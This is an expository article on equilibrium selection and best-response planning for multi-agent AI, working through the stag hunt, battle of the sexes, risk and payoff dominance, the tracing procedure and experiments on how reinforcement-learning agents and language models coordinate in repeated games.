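# Equilibrium selection and best-response planning in multi-agent AI

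## Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium as a rule for control

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several decision-makers do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Economists use the concept to analyse markets and auctions, and biologists use it to explain how animals behave towards one another. Researchers in artificial intelligence also adopted it as a rule that a program could use to choose its actions when it interacts with other programs or people.

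Nash equilibrium has two problems as a rule for control. Many games have several equilibria, and picking or predicting one of them is the problem of equilibrium selection. An equilibrium strategy can also be a poor choice when the other agents do not play theirs. The main alternative, best-response planning, starts from a forecast of what the other agents will do and looks for the actions with the highest payoff against it.

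### Payoffs, conjectures and best responses

A game in its simplest form consists of a list of agents (game theorists call them players), with a set of actions and a payoff function for each agent. Agent i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number to every combination of the agents' actions. The number covers everything the agent cares about, including any concern it has for how well the others do. All the agents choose at the same time, without seeing what the others choose.

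The stag hunt is a standard example. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other chooses Stag | Other chooses Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines a version in which the safe action has the same payoff whatever the others do. In the game here, by contrast, Hare yields 8 if the other hunter chooses Stag and 7 otherwise. Each agent therefore prefers the other to choose Stag, whatever it plans to do itself.

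An agent can play a pure strategy, which is a single action, or a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its actions. The payoff of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff. We write σᵢ for agent i's strategy and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the other agents. An agent's conjecture is its own probability distribution over the others' actions. It may come from long observation, a theory of how the others think, or a guess, and it may be wrong. A best response to a conjecture is a strategy that gives the agent the highest expected payoff under that conjecture.

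In the stag hunt, an agent's conjecture is the probability p that the other agent chooses Stag. The expected payoff is 9p for Stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p for Hare. Stag is the better choice when 9p > 7 + p, that is, when p is above 7/8. Even an agent that is 80 percent sure its partner will choose Stag expects 7.2 from Stag and 7.8 from Hare, so its best response is Hare.

At p = 7/8, both actions have an expected payoff of 7.875, and so does any mixture of them. More generally, a mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is also a best response, because expected payoff is linear in the mixture's probabilities.

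### Nash equilibrium

A set of strategies σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′ open to that agent,

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ).

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to the other agents' strategies. Equivalently, every agent best-responds to its conjecture about the others' strategies, and every conjecture is correct. The requirement that conjectures be correct is easy to overlook, but it is a substantial part of the condition.

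The stag hunt has two pure-strategy equilibria. If both agents choose Stag, an agent that switches to Hare cuts its payoff from 9 to 8. If both choose Hare, an agent that switches to Stag cuts its payoff from 7 to 0. The two mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, because the stag hunter could raise its payoff from 0 to 7 by switching to Hare, and the hare hunter could raise its payoff from 8 to 9 by switching to Stag.

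In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise. An agent will mix Stag and Hare only if both actions give it the same expected payoff, which happens only when the other agent chooses Stag with probability 7/8. The game is symmetric, so both must play Stag with probability 7/8. They then catch the stag together 49 times in 64, choose different actions 14 times in 64, and both hunt hares once in 64. Each agent's expected payoff is 7.875. Oddly, neither agent has any positive reason to choose 7/8 itself, which is just the probability that leaves the other agent indifferent.

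Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may use mixed strategies. In the proof, each agent starts with an arbitrary mixed strategy and shifts probability towards any action that has a higher expected payoff than its current mixture, by an amount that grows with the gain. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged.

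Any unchanged set is an equilibrium. Each agent's mixture uses at least one action whose payoff is no higher than the mixture's, and that action gains no weight. If another action gained weight, the first action's share would shrink and the set would change. So in an unchanged set no action gains weight, which means that no agent has an action with a higher payoff than its mixture.

The argument proves that at least one equilibrium exists but does not determine how many there are. In one of Nash's examples, two agents each receive 1 if their choices match and each lose 10 if they do not. This game has three equilibria, and Nash labelled it "unsolvable".

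### Guarantees, plans and mistakes

In one class of games equilibrium comes with an extra assurance. A two-player game is zero-sum if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so that u₁ = −u₂. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that such a game, if finite, has a value v:

v = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

The first agent can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least v, even if the second learns its strategy in advance, and the second can limit the first's average payoff to at most v. In an equilibrium, both do so.

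*Reasoning with Imperfect Information*, part of an online AI textbook at artint.info, illustrates this with a penalty kick. Left and right are from each player's own viewpoint, and the players face each other, so a goalkeeper who jumps right moves away from a ball that the kicker shoots right. When the kicker shoots right, the chance of a goal is 0.9 if the goalkeeper jumps right and 0.3 otherwise. When the kicker shoots left, it is 0.6 if the goalkeeper jumps left and 0.2 otherwise. (The chances of a goal and of a save add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't affect the strategy.) A kicker who shoots right with probability 0.4 scores with probability 0.48 whichever way the goalkeeper jumps. A goalkeeper who jumps right with probability 0.3 concedes with probability 0.48 whichever way the kicker shoots. Neither player needs to forecast the other's choice to get this result. A good forecast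 would still help, because a kicker who always shoots left against a goalkeeper who always jumps left scores with probability 0.6.

Outside zero-sum games, an agent can also work out the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) call this its minimax payoff. In the stag hunt, an agent guarantees itself 7 by choosing Hare. But the two hunters' interests are not opposed, and an agent that considers only its guaranteed payoff gives up any chance of 9.

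In a sequential game, the agents move in turn and may see earlier moves. A strategy is then a complete plan that includes an action for every situation in which the agent might have to move, even those that never come up. Suppose the second hunter sees the first one's choice and plans to answer Stag with Stag and Hare with Hare. The first hunter's best response is Stag, and both get 9. The equilibrium path consists of the situations the agents reach when everyone follows the equilibrium, in this case Stag and then Stag. The second hunter's answer to Hare is part of the equilibrium strategy even though it lies off this path.

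Arguments about what rational agents will do in such games usually rely on assumptions of common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. At that point the fact is only mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud, because then everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Game theorists often assume that the payoffs and the agents' rationality are common knowledge, which is a strong assumption about agents who have never met.

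Even an agent with a clear conjecture may fail to find the best response to it, or may depart from it on purpose in order to explore. A common model of such behaviour is the logit response. If μᵢ is the conjecture of agent i, the agent chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ uᵢ(a, μᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(λ uᵢ(b, μᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of the agent's actions b and λ ≥ 0 measures how precisely it responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses uniformly at random. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches an exact best response. Take an agent in the stag hunt that gives its partner a 3/4 chance of choosing Stag. Hare is then better by exactly 1 (7.75 against 6.75). With λ = 1 the agent still chooses Stag about 27 percent of the time, and with λ = 5 it does so less than 1 percent of the time. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is the main attraction of the model over one in which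 all errors are equally likely.

### Describing a settled system and directing an agent

Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis, and *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a Nobel seminar, discusses both. In the "mass-action" interpretation, each position in the game has its own large population, from which a player is drawn at random each round. The players need not understand the game and only learn from experience which actions bring higher payoffs. If the frequencies of the actions become stable, players must be using only actions that do best against those frequencies, so the frequencies form an equilibrium.

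The other reading concerns a game that rational agents play once, with full knowledge of its structure. Nash argued that a rational prediction of their behaviour should be unique, that the agents should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to act differently. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition. Nash called this reading "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". Eric van Damme pointed out at the seminar that the argument relies on the game having only one equilibrium.

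The first reading describes a system whose behavior has already settled. Someone who has watched a village hunt hares for years can correctly call the habit an equilibrium and explain why no hunter changes alone. A program that has to choose an action today may not know whether its companions have settled into a habit, or which one. The second reading is closer to what the program needs, but it yields a clear recommendation only if its assumptions hold.

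How much this matters depends on who controls the other agents. Shoham and his co-authors separate two engineering problems that researchers on multi-agent learning had often run together. In one, a single designer programs every agent, as with a team of robots that share a goal. The designer can work out a good joint plan and give each agent its part. Shoham and his co-authors see little role for equilibrium analysis here, since the agents cannot depart from their instructions. A designer of both hunters would assign Stag to each. This assignment happens to be an equilibrium, which is useful if the hunters later gain some discretion, but the designer never faces the troublesome kind of selection problem.

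In the other problem, the designer builds one agent that will meet agents built by other people, as entrants do in the Trading Agent Competition, a contest between trading programs. Nobody can assign an equilibrium to the whole group, so the other agents are part of the environment. The designer wants a strategy that earns a high payoff against the agents it is likely to meet, and reaching an equilibrium has no value in itself.

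Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, find equilibrium insufficient as a "general control paradigm" for an agent of this second sort. The paper introduces the I-POMDP, a planning model whose hidden state includes models of the other agents. They accept that Nash equilibria are useful for describing a system once it is stable, but they make two objections to using them for control, both of which they trace to earlier game theorists.

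The first complaint is that a game may have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them. In the stag hunt, both players choose Stag in one equilibrium, both choose Hare in another, and both randomize between the two in the third. Theorists have proposed criteria for choosing, such as risk dominance, which favours Hare here, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't include one.

The second is incompleteness, because an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do when it believes that the others may not play their equilibrium strategies. If a hunter thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a partner will choose Stag, knowing that Stag with Stag is an equilibrium does not determine the hunter's best choice. The payoffs and the forecast together do, because they give Stag an expected payoff of 5.4 and Hare 7.6.

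## Why many equilibria are a problem for an agent that must act

Games with several equilibria are common, and the number of equilibria can grow very quickly with the number of actions. In some games, an agent can play its part of any equilibrium and lose nothing. In others, two agents that play their parts of different equilibria can end up with a result that neither would have chosen.

### How many equilibria a game can have

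In a matching game, two agents each pick one of n actions, and each receives 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. This game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, which is 7 for three actions and 1,023 for ten.

To see why, suppose the second agent picks action a with probability y. Picking a then gives the first agent an expected payoff of y, so its best responses are the actions that the second agent is most likely to pick. The same holds with the roles reversed. In an equilibrium, every action that one agent uses must be among the other's most likely ones, so both agents must use the same set of actions and pick each action in it with equal probability. Each non-empty set of actions gives one such equilibrium, so a game with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. An equilibrium that uses k actions gives each agent an expected payoff of 1/k, so with ten actions the payoffs range from 1 down to 0.1.

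Two agents with identical payoffs and n actions each can face at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, according to a result that von Stengel (2012) cites in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria*. (This excludes degenerate games, which can have infinitely many.) Quint and Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that the same limit holds for all two-player games with n actions each. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024) proved this for five actions, the last open case, in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*. The conjecture is false for six or more actions, because von Stengel had already found a six-action game with 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63.

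*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that some of these record-breaking games need payoffs so precise that they are unlikely to arise in practice. But ordinary games can also have many equilibria. The paper cites a proof that when payoffs are drawn at random, under certain assumptions about the distribution, the expected number of equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the game.

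Repeating a game adds many more equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each scores 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 10 and the other scores 0. If they play once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, because each agent scores higher by defecting whatever the other does.

If the agents play repeatedly with no known end, and each round's payoff counts δ times as much as the previous round's, with δ below 1, defecting in every round is still an equilibrium. When δ is at least 0.4, it is also an equilibrium for both agents to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Under these strategies, an agent that keeps cooperating averages 8 per round. An agent that defects gets 10 once and at most 5 per round afterward, for a weighted average of at most 10(1 − δ) + 5δ, which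 is no more than 8 when δ is at least 0.4.

Unequal arrangements can also be stable. Suppose the agents repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and only the first agent defects in the third. The first agent averages about 8.67 per round and the second about 5.33. This is unfair to the second agent, but if any departure from the cycle leads to permanent defection, it would then get only 5 per round. With δ at 0.95, neither agent gains by breaking the cycle. The same cycle with the roles reversed, which favours the second agent, is also an equilibrium.

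The general result is the folk theorem. If the agents are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce, as long as each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it (here, 5). The repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has a continuum of equilibria, while the one-shot game has only one.

This example works only if the game has no known last round. If both agents know that the tenth round is the last, they will defect in it regardless of what came before. Nothing then deters defection in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

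### Why the number of equilibria does not matter in zero-sum games

A two-player zero-sum game can also have many equilibria, but the agents do not need to agree on one. Suppose they compute different equilibria and each plays its own strategy from the one it found. The first agent's strategy guarantees it at least the game's value, v, and the second agent's strategy holds the first to at most v, so the first agent's payoff must be v. Neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies also form an equilibrium.

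Game theorists call this property interchangeability. It lets an agent compute its part of an equilibrium without considering which equilibrium its opponent prefers. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this computation, whereas finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is believed to be hard. Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, so he labelled his matching example "unsolvable". He had already noted in *Equilibrium points in n person games* that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the agents the same expected payoffs, and that this "need not occur in general".

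Suppose one hunter in the stag hunt works out that Stag with Stag is an equilibrium and plays Stag, while the other works out that Hare with Hare is an equilibrium and plays Hare. Neither has miscalculated, yet the first gets 0. Stag is an equilibrium strategy, but it guarantees nothing against a partner who has a different equilibrium in mind. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introduction to the subject for AI researchers, writes that when a game has several equilibria, "we do not know which one will be chosen, if any". The "if any" applies here because Stag against Hare is not an equilibrium.

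With three or more players, interchangeability can fail even when the payoffs always sum to zero. For example, the stag hunt becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and pays the hunters whatever they win, but the hunters can still mismatch. The two-player argument requires a single opponent whose gain is always the agent's loss, and neither hunter has one. When a hunter switches from Stag to Hare, the other hunter loses and the third player benefits.

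Facebook AI used the Lemonade Stand game to make the same point when it presented Pluribus, its six-player poker program. Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, and the players can achieve it in infinitely many ways. On a clock face, three players could stand at 12, 4 and 8, or at 1, 5 and 9. If one player follows the first arrangement and goes to 12 while the other two follow the second and go to 5 and 9, the gaps between them are unequal, at five, four and three hours.

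A player in this game can't rely on an equilibrium strategy for protection either. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) analyses a version in which the three players' payoffs sum to 24, so an equal share is 8. Two players who coordinate against the third can limit its payoff to 6 and share the other 18.

### Disputes over which equilibrium is fair

In the matching game, the agents do not care which action they match on, so a message or a shared habit is enough to solve their problem. The two hunters agree about which equilibrium is best, but the risk of hunting the stag alone holds them back. The battle of the sexes, which many authors now call Bach or Stravinsky, adds a conflict of interest. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a Bach concert and the other prefers Stravinsky.

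| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and each leaves one agent with 2 and the other with 1. The agents' positions are symmetric, so a rule that treats them alike cannot pick either outcome. The only equilibrium that treats them alike is mixed. If the second agent chooses Bach with probability q, the first expects 2q from Bach and 1 − q from Stravinsky. These are equal when q is 1/3. By symmetry, each agent goes to its own favourite concert with probability 2/3.

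This is fair, but the agents fail to coordinate five times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. An agent that always gave way to the other would get 1.

If both agents see the same coin toss, they can do much better by going to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. But they must first agree on which coin to use and what heads means, which is itself a small equilibrium selection problem.

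In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a game a pure coordination problem if the agents have identical interests over its efficient equilibria, and a bargaining problem if their preferences over these equilibria conflict. An equilibrium is efficient if no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. Stastny and colleagues regard the symmetric battle of the sexes as a fairly easy bargaining problem because, by every impartial standard of fairness, the agents should flip a coin if one is available.

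Asymmetric cases are harder. Suppose meeting at the Bach concert gives the first agent a payoff of 4 and the second a payoff of 1, while meeting at the Stravinsky concert gives each agent 2. Three familiar standards for comparing these outcomes give three different results.

| | Average payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Stravinsky** | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
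| **Fair coin** | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that maximises the total payoff will insist on Bach, and one that looks after the worse-off party will insist on Stravinsky. An agent that maximises the product of the payoffs, a standard Nash proposed for bargaining, will prefer the coin toss. Impartial standards can still rule out some equilibria. If one equilibrium pays 15 and 10 and another pays 1 and 11, no impartial standard would select the second. But these standards can't settle a disagreement between two people who each rely on a respectable principle, and more communication won't necessarily settle it either.

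### What happens when separately built agents meet

Stastny and his co-authors tested this with agents that learned by trial and error. They imagined two organisations that each train an agent privately and then let the agents meet. To imitate this, they compared self-play, in which agents face their training partners, with cross-play, in which they face agents from separate training runs.

One group of agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Each of these agents learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen standard of welfare, and a punishment policy for partners that defect. The other group used LOLA, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. LOLA agents have no explicit standard of welfare.

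In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. The results were worse in a repeated version of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game and in a coin game with a similar conflict. Scores fell slightly when the two agents followed the same standard of welfare and steeply when the standards differed. Even without an explicit standard, LOLA settled on different efficient outcomes in different runs, so its agents often failed to coordinate when paired across runs. In the second coin game, some tit-for-tat agents wrongly treated a partner's attempt at a fairer split as defection and punished it.

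Stastny and colleagues connect these failures to the folk theorem. They note that an equilibrium in a repeated game amounts to a norm that specifies how to behave, how to detect violations and how to punish them. An agent that has learned one norm may have no sensible response to a partner that follows another.

Their remedy was to give each agent a list of acceptable standards and let it switch when its partner seemed to follow a different one. Coordination in the Bach or Stravinsky game then failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either standard ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only one. This gives designers a reason to keep the list short, but two short lists may not overlap. The agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly, which made their task easier than most real negotiations.

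Language models also bring habits from training to such games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 ten-round games against one another. GPT-4, the strongest of them, earned 99 percent of its highest possible score in games where both players want the same outcome, but 80 percent in the family that includes the battle of the sexes. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because a player in that family can reach the highest possible score only if its partner always gives way.

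In one experiment, GPT-4 played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes with a partner. GPT-4 scored 10 and its partner 7 if both chose football, the scores were reversed if both chose ballet, and neither scored if their choices differed. Any fixed sequence of football and ballet is an equilibrium if both players follow it, so there are 1,024 such equilibria, even though the players know when the game ends. People often settle on taking turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options.

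GPT-4 chose football every time while its partner alternated, so the two matched in only half the rounds. At those payoffs, GPT-4 earns 50 points over ten rounds and its partner 35, whereas taking turns would give each of them 85. Both players did badly because their strategies came from different equilibria. The pattern persisted when the experimenters changed the order of the options, their labels and the story around the game.

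GPT-4 could predict that its partner would keep alternating, so it had no reason to hold out for the partner to give in eventually. When the experimenters asked it to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards but did not act on the prediction. When it watched the game as an outsider, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 3. When the prompt told GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it took turns from round 5. In a further experiment with 195 people, those who played with this version of GPT-4 coordinated more often and scored higher in the battle of the sexes than those who played with the ordinary one.

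Newer models than GPT-4 have done better, though unevenly. In the repeated battle of the sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the final round and GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that letting models talk to each other consistently helped in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to hurt in the battle of the sexes. The models may have used their messages to push for the outcome each preferred, but this is a guess. The results also varied widely between languages and models, and the experimenters ran fewer repetitions of the battle of the sexes to save computing costs.

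Differences between models may be a larger obstacle than the weakness of any one model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including the same battle of the sexes and a version with the two players' preferences swapped. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarizes the results as a 48-fold difference in cooperation rates across the models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding information to the prompt can easily change how a model plays. An agent that knows only that its partner is a language model therefore has little idea which equilibrium the partner expects.

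## Choosing an equilibrium by principle

Separately built agents could avoid mismatches if they all used the same rule for choosing an equilibrium. Because the agents may never have interacted, the rule would have to work from the description of the game alone. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed such a rule in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Their theory compares equilibria in two ways, which lead to different choices in the stag hunt.

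### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every agent more. Each hunter gets 9 when both choose Stag and 7 when both choose Hare, so Stag payoff-dominates Hare.

Risk dominance ranks equilibria by what the agents would lose by deviating from them. In a game with two agents and two actions each, we calculate how much each agent loses if it alone leaves an equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. In the stag hunt, each hunter loses 1 by leaving the Stag equilibrium and 7 by leaving the Hare equilibrium. The products are 1 and 49, so Hare risk-dominates Stag.

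The product measures how confident the agents need to be. Suppose the agents would lose a₁ and a₂ by leaving equilibrium A, and b₁ and b₂ by leaving equilibrium B. The first agent prefers its part of A when it thinks the second will play A with a probability above b₁/(a₁ + b₁). The second agent's threshold is b₂/(a₂ + b₂). These two thresholds add up to less than 1 exactly when a₁a₂ is larger than b₁b₂. In the stag hunt, each hunter needs to be 7/8 sure before choosing Stag, so the thresholds add up to 1.75. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a conjecture that the other agent is equally likely to play either action. Here that action is Hare, which gives 7.5, while Stag gives 4.5.

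Neither criterion always selects an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, each agent prefers a different equilibrium, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. Both products of losses are 2, so neither risk-dominates the other.

Payoff dominance also depends on numbers that have no effect on either agent's best response. Suppose we subtract 8 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunter chooses Stag. Both choosing Stag now gives each hunter 1, and both choosing Hare still gives each 7. A hunter's own action doesn't affect the subtraction, so it still prefers Stag only when it is more than 7/8 sure that its partner will choose Stag. The products of losses are still 1 and 49, but the payoff-dominant equilibrium is now Hare. Payoff dominance therefore recommends opposite actions in two games that an agent looking only for its own best response would treat alike.

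Harsanyi and Selten knew that the criteria conflict and put payoff dominance first. They reasoned that risk matters only to an agent that is unsure what the others will do. If rational agents choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, and each hunter knows that the other is rational, then neither doubts what the other will do and Stag carries no risk. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that rational agents choose the better equilibrium. If everyone knew instead that rational agents choose the safer one, the hunters would be just as sure of each other, and Hare would be the best response.

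### Whether talk can secure the better equilibrium

Talking may not settle the matter for the hunters. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that with payoffs like these, an agreement to hunt the stag gives neither hunter any information about whether the other will keep it. A hunter wants its partner to choose Stag even if it plans to choose Hare itself, so sincere and insincere hunters would both propose Stag.

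One reply is that a hunter who is certain its partner will believe the proposal should choose Stag itself, because 9 is more than 8. An insincere proposal therefore makes sense only if the hunter expects it to be only partly persuasive. But partial persuasion is common. Suppose a proposal raises the chance that the partner chooses Stag from 50 to 80 percent. A hunter who then chooses Hare expects 7.8 instead of 7.5, and Hare is still its best response. The partner can work this out too, so it has reason to discount the proposal.

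Aumann's argument depends on the extra payoff of 1 that a hare hunter gets when its partner hunts the stag. In Carlsson and van Damme's version, hunting hare has a fixed payoff, so a hunter who plans to do it gains nothing from misleading its partner. This makes a proposal to hunt the stag easier to believe.

In *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Complete Information* (1995), Harsanyi dropped the priority of payoff dominance and made risk dominance the criterion. An agent built on the 1988 theory would therefore choose Stag, and would get 0 if it met an agent built on the 1995 theory, which would choose Hare.

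### The tracing procedure

The product of losses does not directly cover the many games that have more than two equilibria or more than two actions. For these, Harsanyi and Selten used the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi had proposed in 1975. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what each agent initially expects the others to do, and gradually replaces it with what the others actually do.

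Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, write the procedure as a series of games

Gₜ = (1 − t)·G₀ + t·G,

where t runs from 0 to 1. In G₀ each action pays what it would earn on average against the prior, so an agent's payoff does not depend on the others and its best action is usually obvious. G is the real game. As t rises, the procedure follows the equilibrium of Gₜ along a continuous path. In almost all games, this path leads to a single equilibrium of G.

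In the stag hunt, suppose the prior gives each hunter a probability p₀ of choosing Stag, and the other hunter actually chooses Stag with probability q. A hunter in Gₜ then acts as if its partner chose Stag with probability

r = (1 − t)p₀ + tq,

and Stag is its best response when r is above 7/8. With p₀ = 1/2, both hunters start with Hare. While both play Hare, q is 0 and r is at most 1/2, so neither ever has a reason to switch, and the procedure ends at Hare. From t = 3/4 onwards, both choosing Stag is also an equilibrium of Gₜ, but no continuous path connects it to the starting point.

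With p₀ = 0.9, the expected payoff is 8.1 for Stag and 7.9 for Hare at the start, so both hunters begin with Stag. Then q is 1 and r stays at 0.9 or more, so the procedure ends at Stag. Changing only the prior has changed which equilibrium the procedure selects.

If the hunters start with different priors, the result depends on which one switches first. Suppose the first hunter initially assigns probability 0.5 to its partner choosing Stag, and the second assigns 0.9. At first, the first hunter plays Hare and the second plays Stag. The second hunter's r falls below 7/8 when t reaches about 0.03, and it switches to Hare. The first would have switched to Stag only at t = 3/4, so both end at Hare.

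Harsanyi and Selten specified how to calculate the prior. To compare two equilibria, they assumed that each agent expects the others to play the first with probability z and the second with probability 1 − z, and best-responds to that belief. They treated all values of z between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A hunter then chooses Stag only if its z is above 7/8, which happens with probability 1/8. The prior on Stag is therefore 1/8, and tracing leads to Hare. In any game with two agents, two actions each and two such equilibria, tracing from this prior selects the same equilibrium as comparing products of losses.

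This removes the agents' discretion, but the assumption that all values of z are equally likely does not follow from the game. A designer who has watched hunters cooperate for years has no reason to accept a prior of 1/8. Two agents will reliably reach the same equilibrium only if they use the same procedure and form priors the same way, which an agent cannot check by studying the payoffs.

### Axioms that rule out refinements

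Some theorists instead start with a list of properties, or axioms, that any acceptable definition of a solution should have, and then prove which definitions have them. Several theorems of this kind count against all refinements, which are stricter definitions of equilibrium that discard some Nash equilibria. For example, a rule that accepts only Stag or only Hare in the stag hunt is a refinement.

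Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, used two axioms. The first is that a solution to a game with only one agent must maximise that agent's payoff. The second is that if some agents are fixed at their strategies in a solution, the other agents' strategies must still be a solution to the game that is left. Together, these axioms allow only Nash equilibria, because fixing everyone but one agent leaves a one-agent game, in which that agent must be maximising its payoff. Norde and his colleagues proved that a rule that satisfies both axioms and finds a solution in every game must accept every Nash equilibrium.

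The stag hunt shows how such an argument works if we add a gamekeeper who can fine each hunter 2 for choosing Stag. With the fine, Hare is better for each hunter whatever the other does. The gamekeeper scores 1 for imposing the fine when both hunters choose Stag, or for not imposing it when they do anything else, and 0 otherwise. If the hunters always chose Stag, the gamekeeper would fine them, and they would switch to Hare. If both randomised, each would have to choose Stag at least 7/8 of the time for the other to be willing to choose it. They would then choose Stag together more than half the time, so the gamekeeper would again impose the fine. The only equilibrium is for both hunters to choose Hare and the gamekeeper not to impose the fine.

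A rule that finds a solution in every game must accept this one. If we fix the gamekeeper's action at doing nothing, we are left with the original stag hunt, and the rule must accept Hare there too. A rule that accepts only Stag therefore breaks the second axiom. A similar argument, using a gamekeeper who can subsidise stag hunting, applies to a rule that accepts only Hare.

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, point out that this result has no implications if the number of agents is fixed. They use three axioms that avoid the problem:

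- If two of an agent's actions give everyone identical payoffs, the agent may divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else.
- If a set of strategies is a solution to two games with the same actions, it is also a solution when a coin toss decides which game the agents play and they choose their strategies before the toss.
- An agent plays an action with positive probability if that action beats all its others whatever the other agents do.

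They proved that among rules that find at least one solution in every game, only the rule that accepts exactly the Nash equilibria satisfies these axioms. Every refinement therefore violates at least one of them.

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 ordering violates the coin-toss axiom. Suppose we change the stag hunt by lowering the first hunter's payoff by 4 whenever the second chooses Stag, and raising the second's payoff by 4 whenever the first chooses Stag. If both choose Stag, they now get 5 and 13. Neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, so the ordering uses risk dominance. The products of losses are still 1 for Stag and 49 for Hare, so it selects Hare, and it does the same if we reverse the hunters' roles. But if a fair coin decides between these two games, the expected payoffs are those of the original stag hunt, and the ordering selects Stag.

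Risk dominance breaks the axiom even when used alone. Suppose two agents get nothing unless their actions match. Matching on A pays each of them 3, while matching on B pays one of them 8 and the other 1. The product of the two agents' payoffs is 9 for A and 8 for B, so risk dominance selects A, whichever agent would get the 8. If a coin toss decides who gets the 8, B has an expected payoff of 4.5 for each agent. Its product is then 20.25, so risk dominance selects B.

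This does not seem to be a mistake by the agents. Before the toss, neither knows whom B will favour, so they no longer have a conflict of interest and both expect a higher payoff from B than from A. The axiom is a reasonable condition on which strategies are acceptable, but it is less convincing as a condition on a rule for choosing between acceptable strategies.

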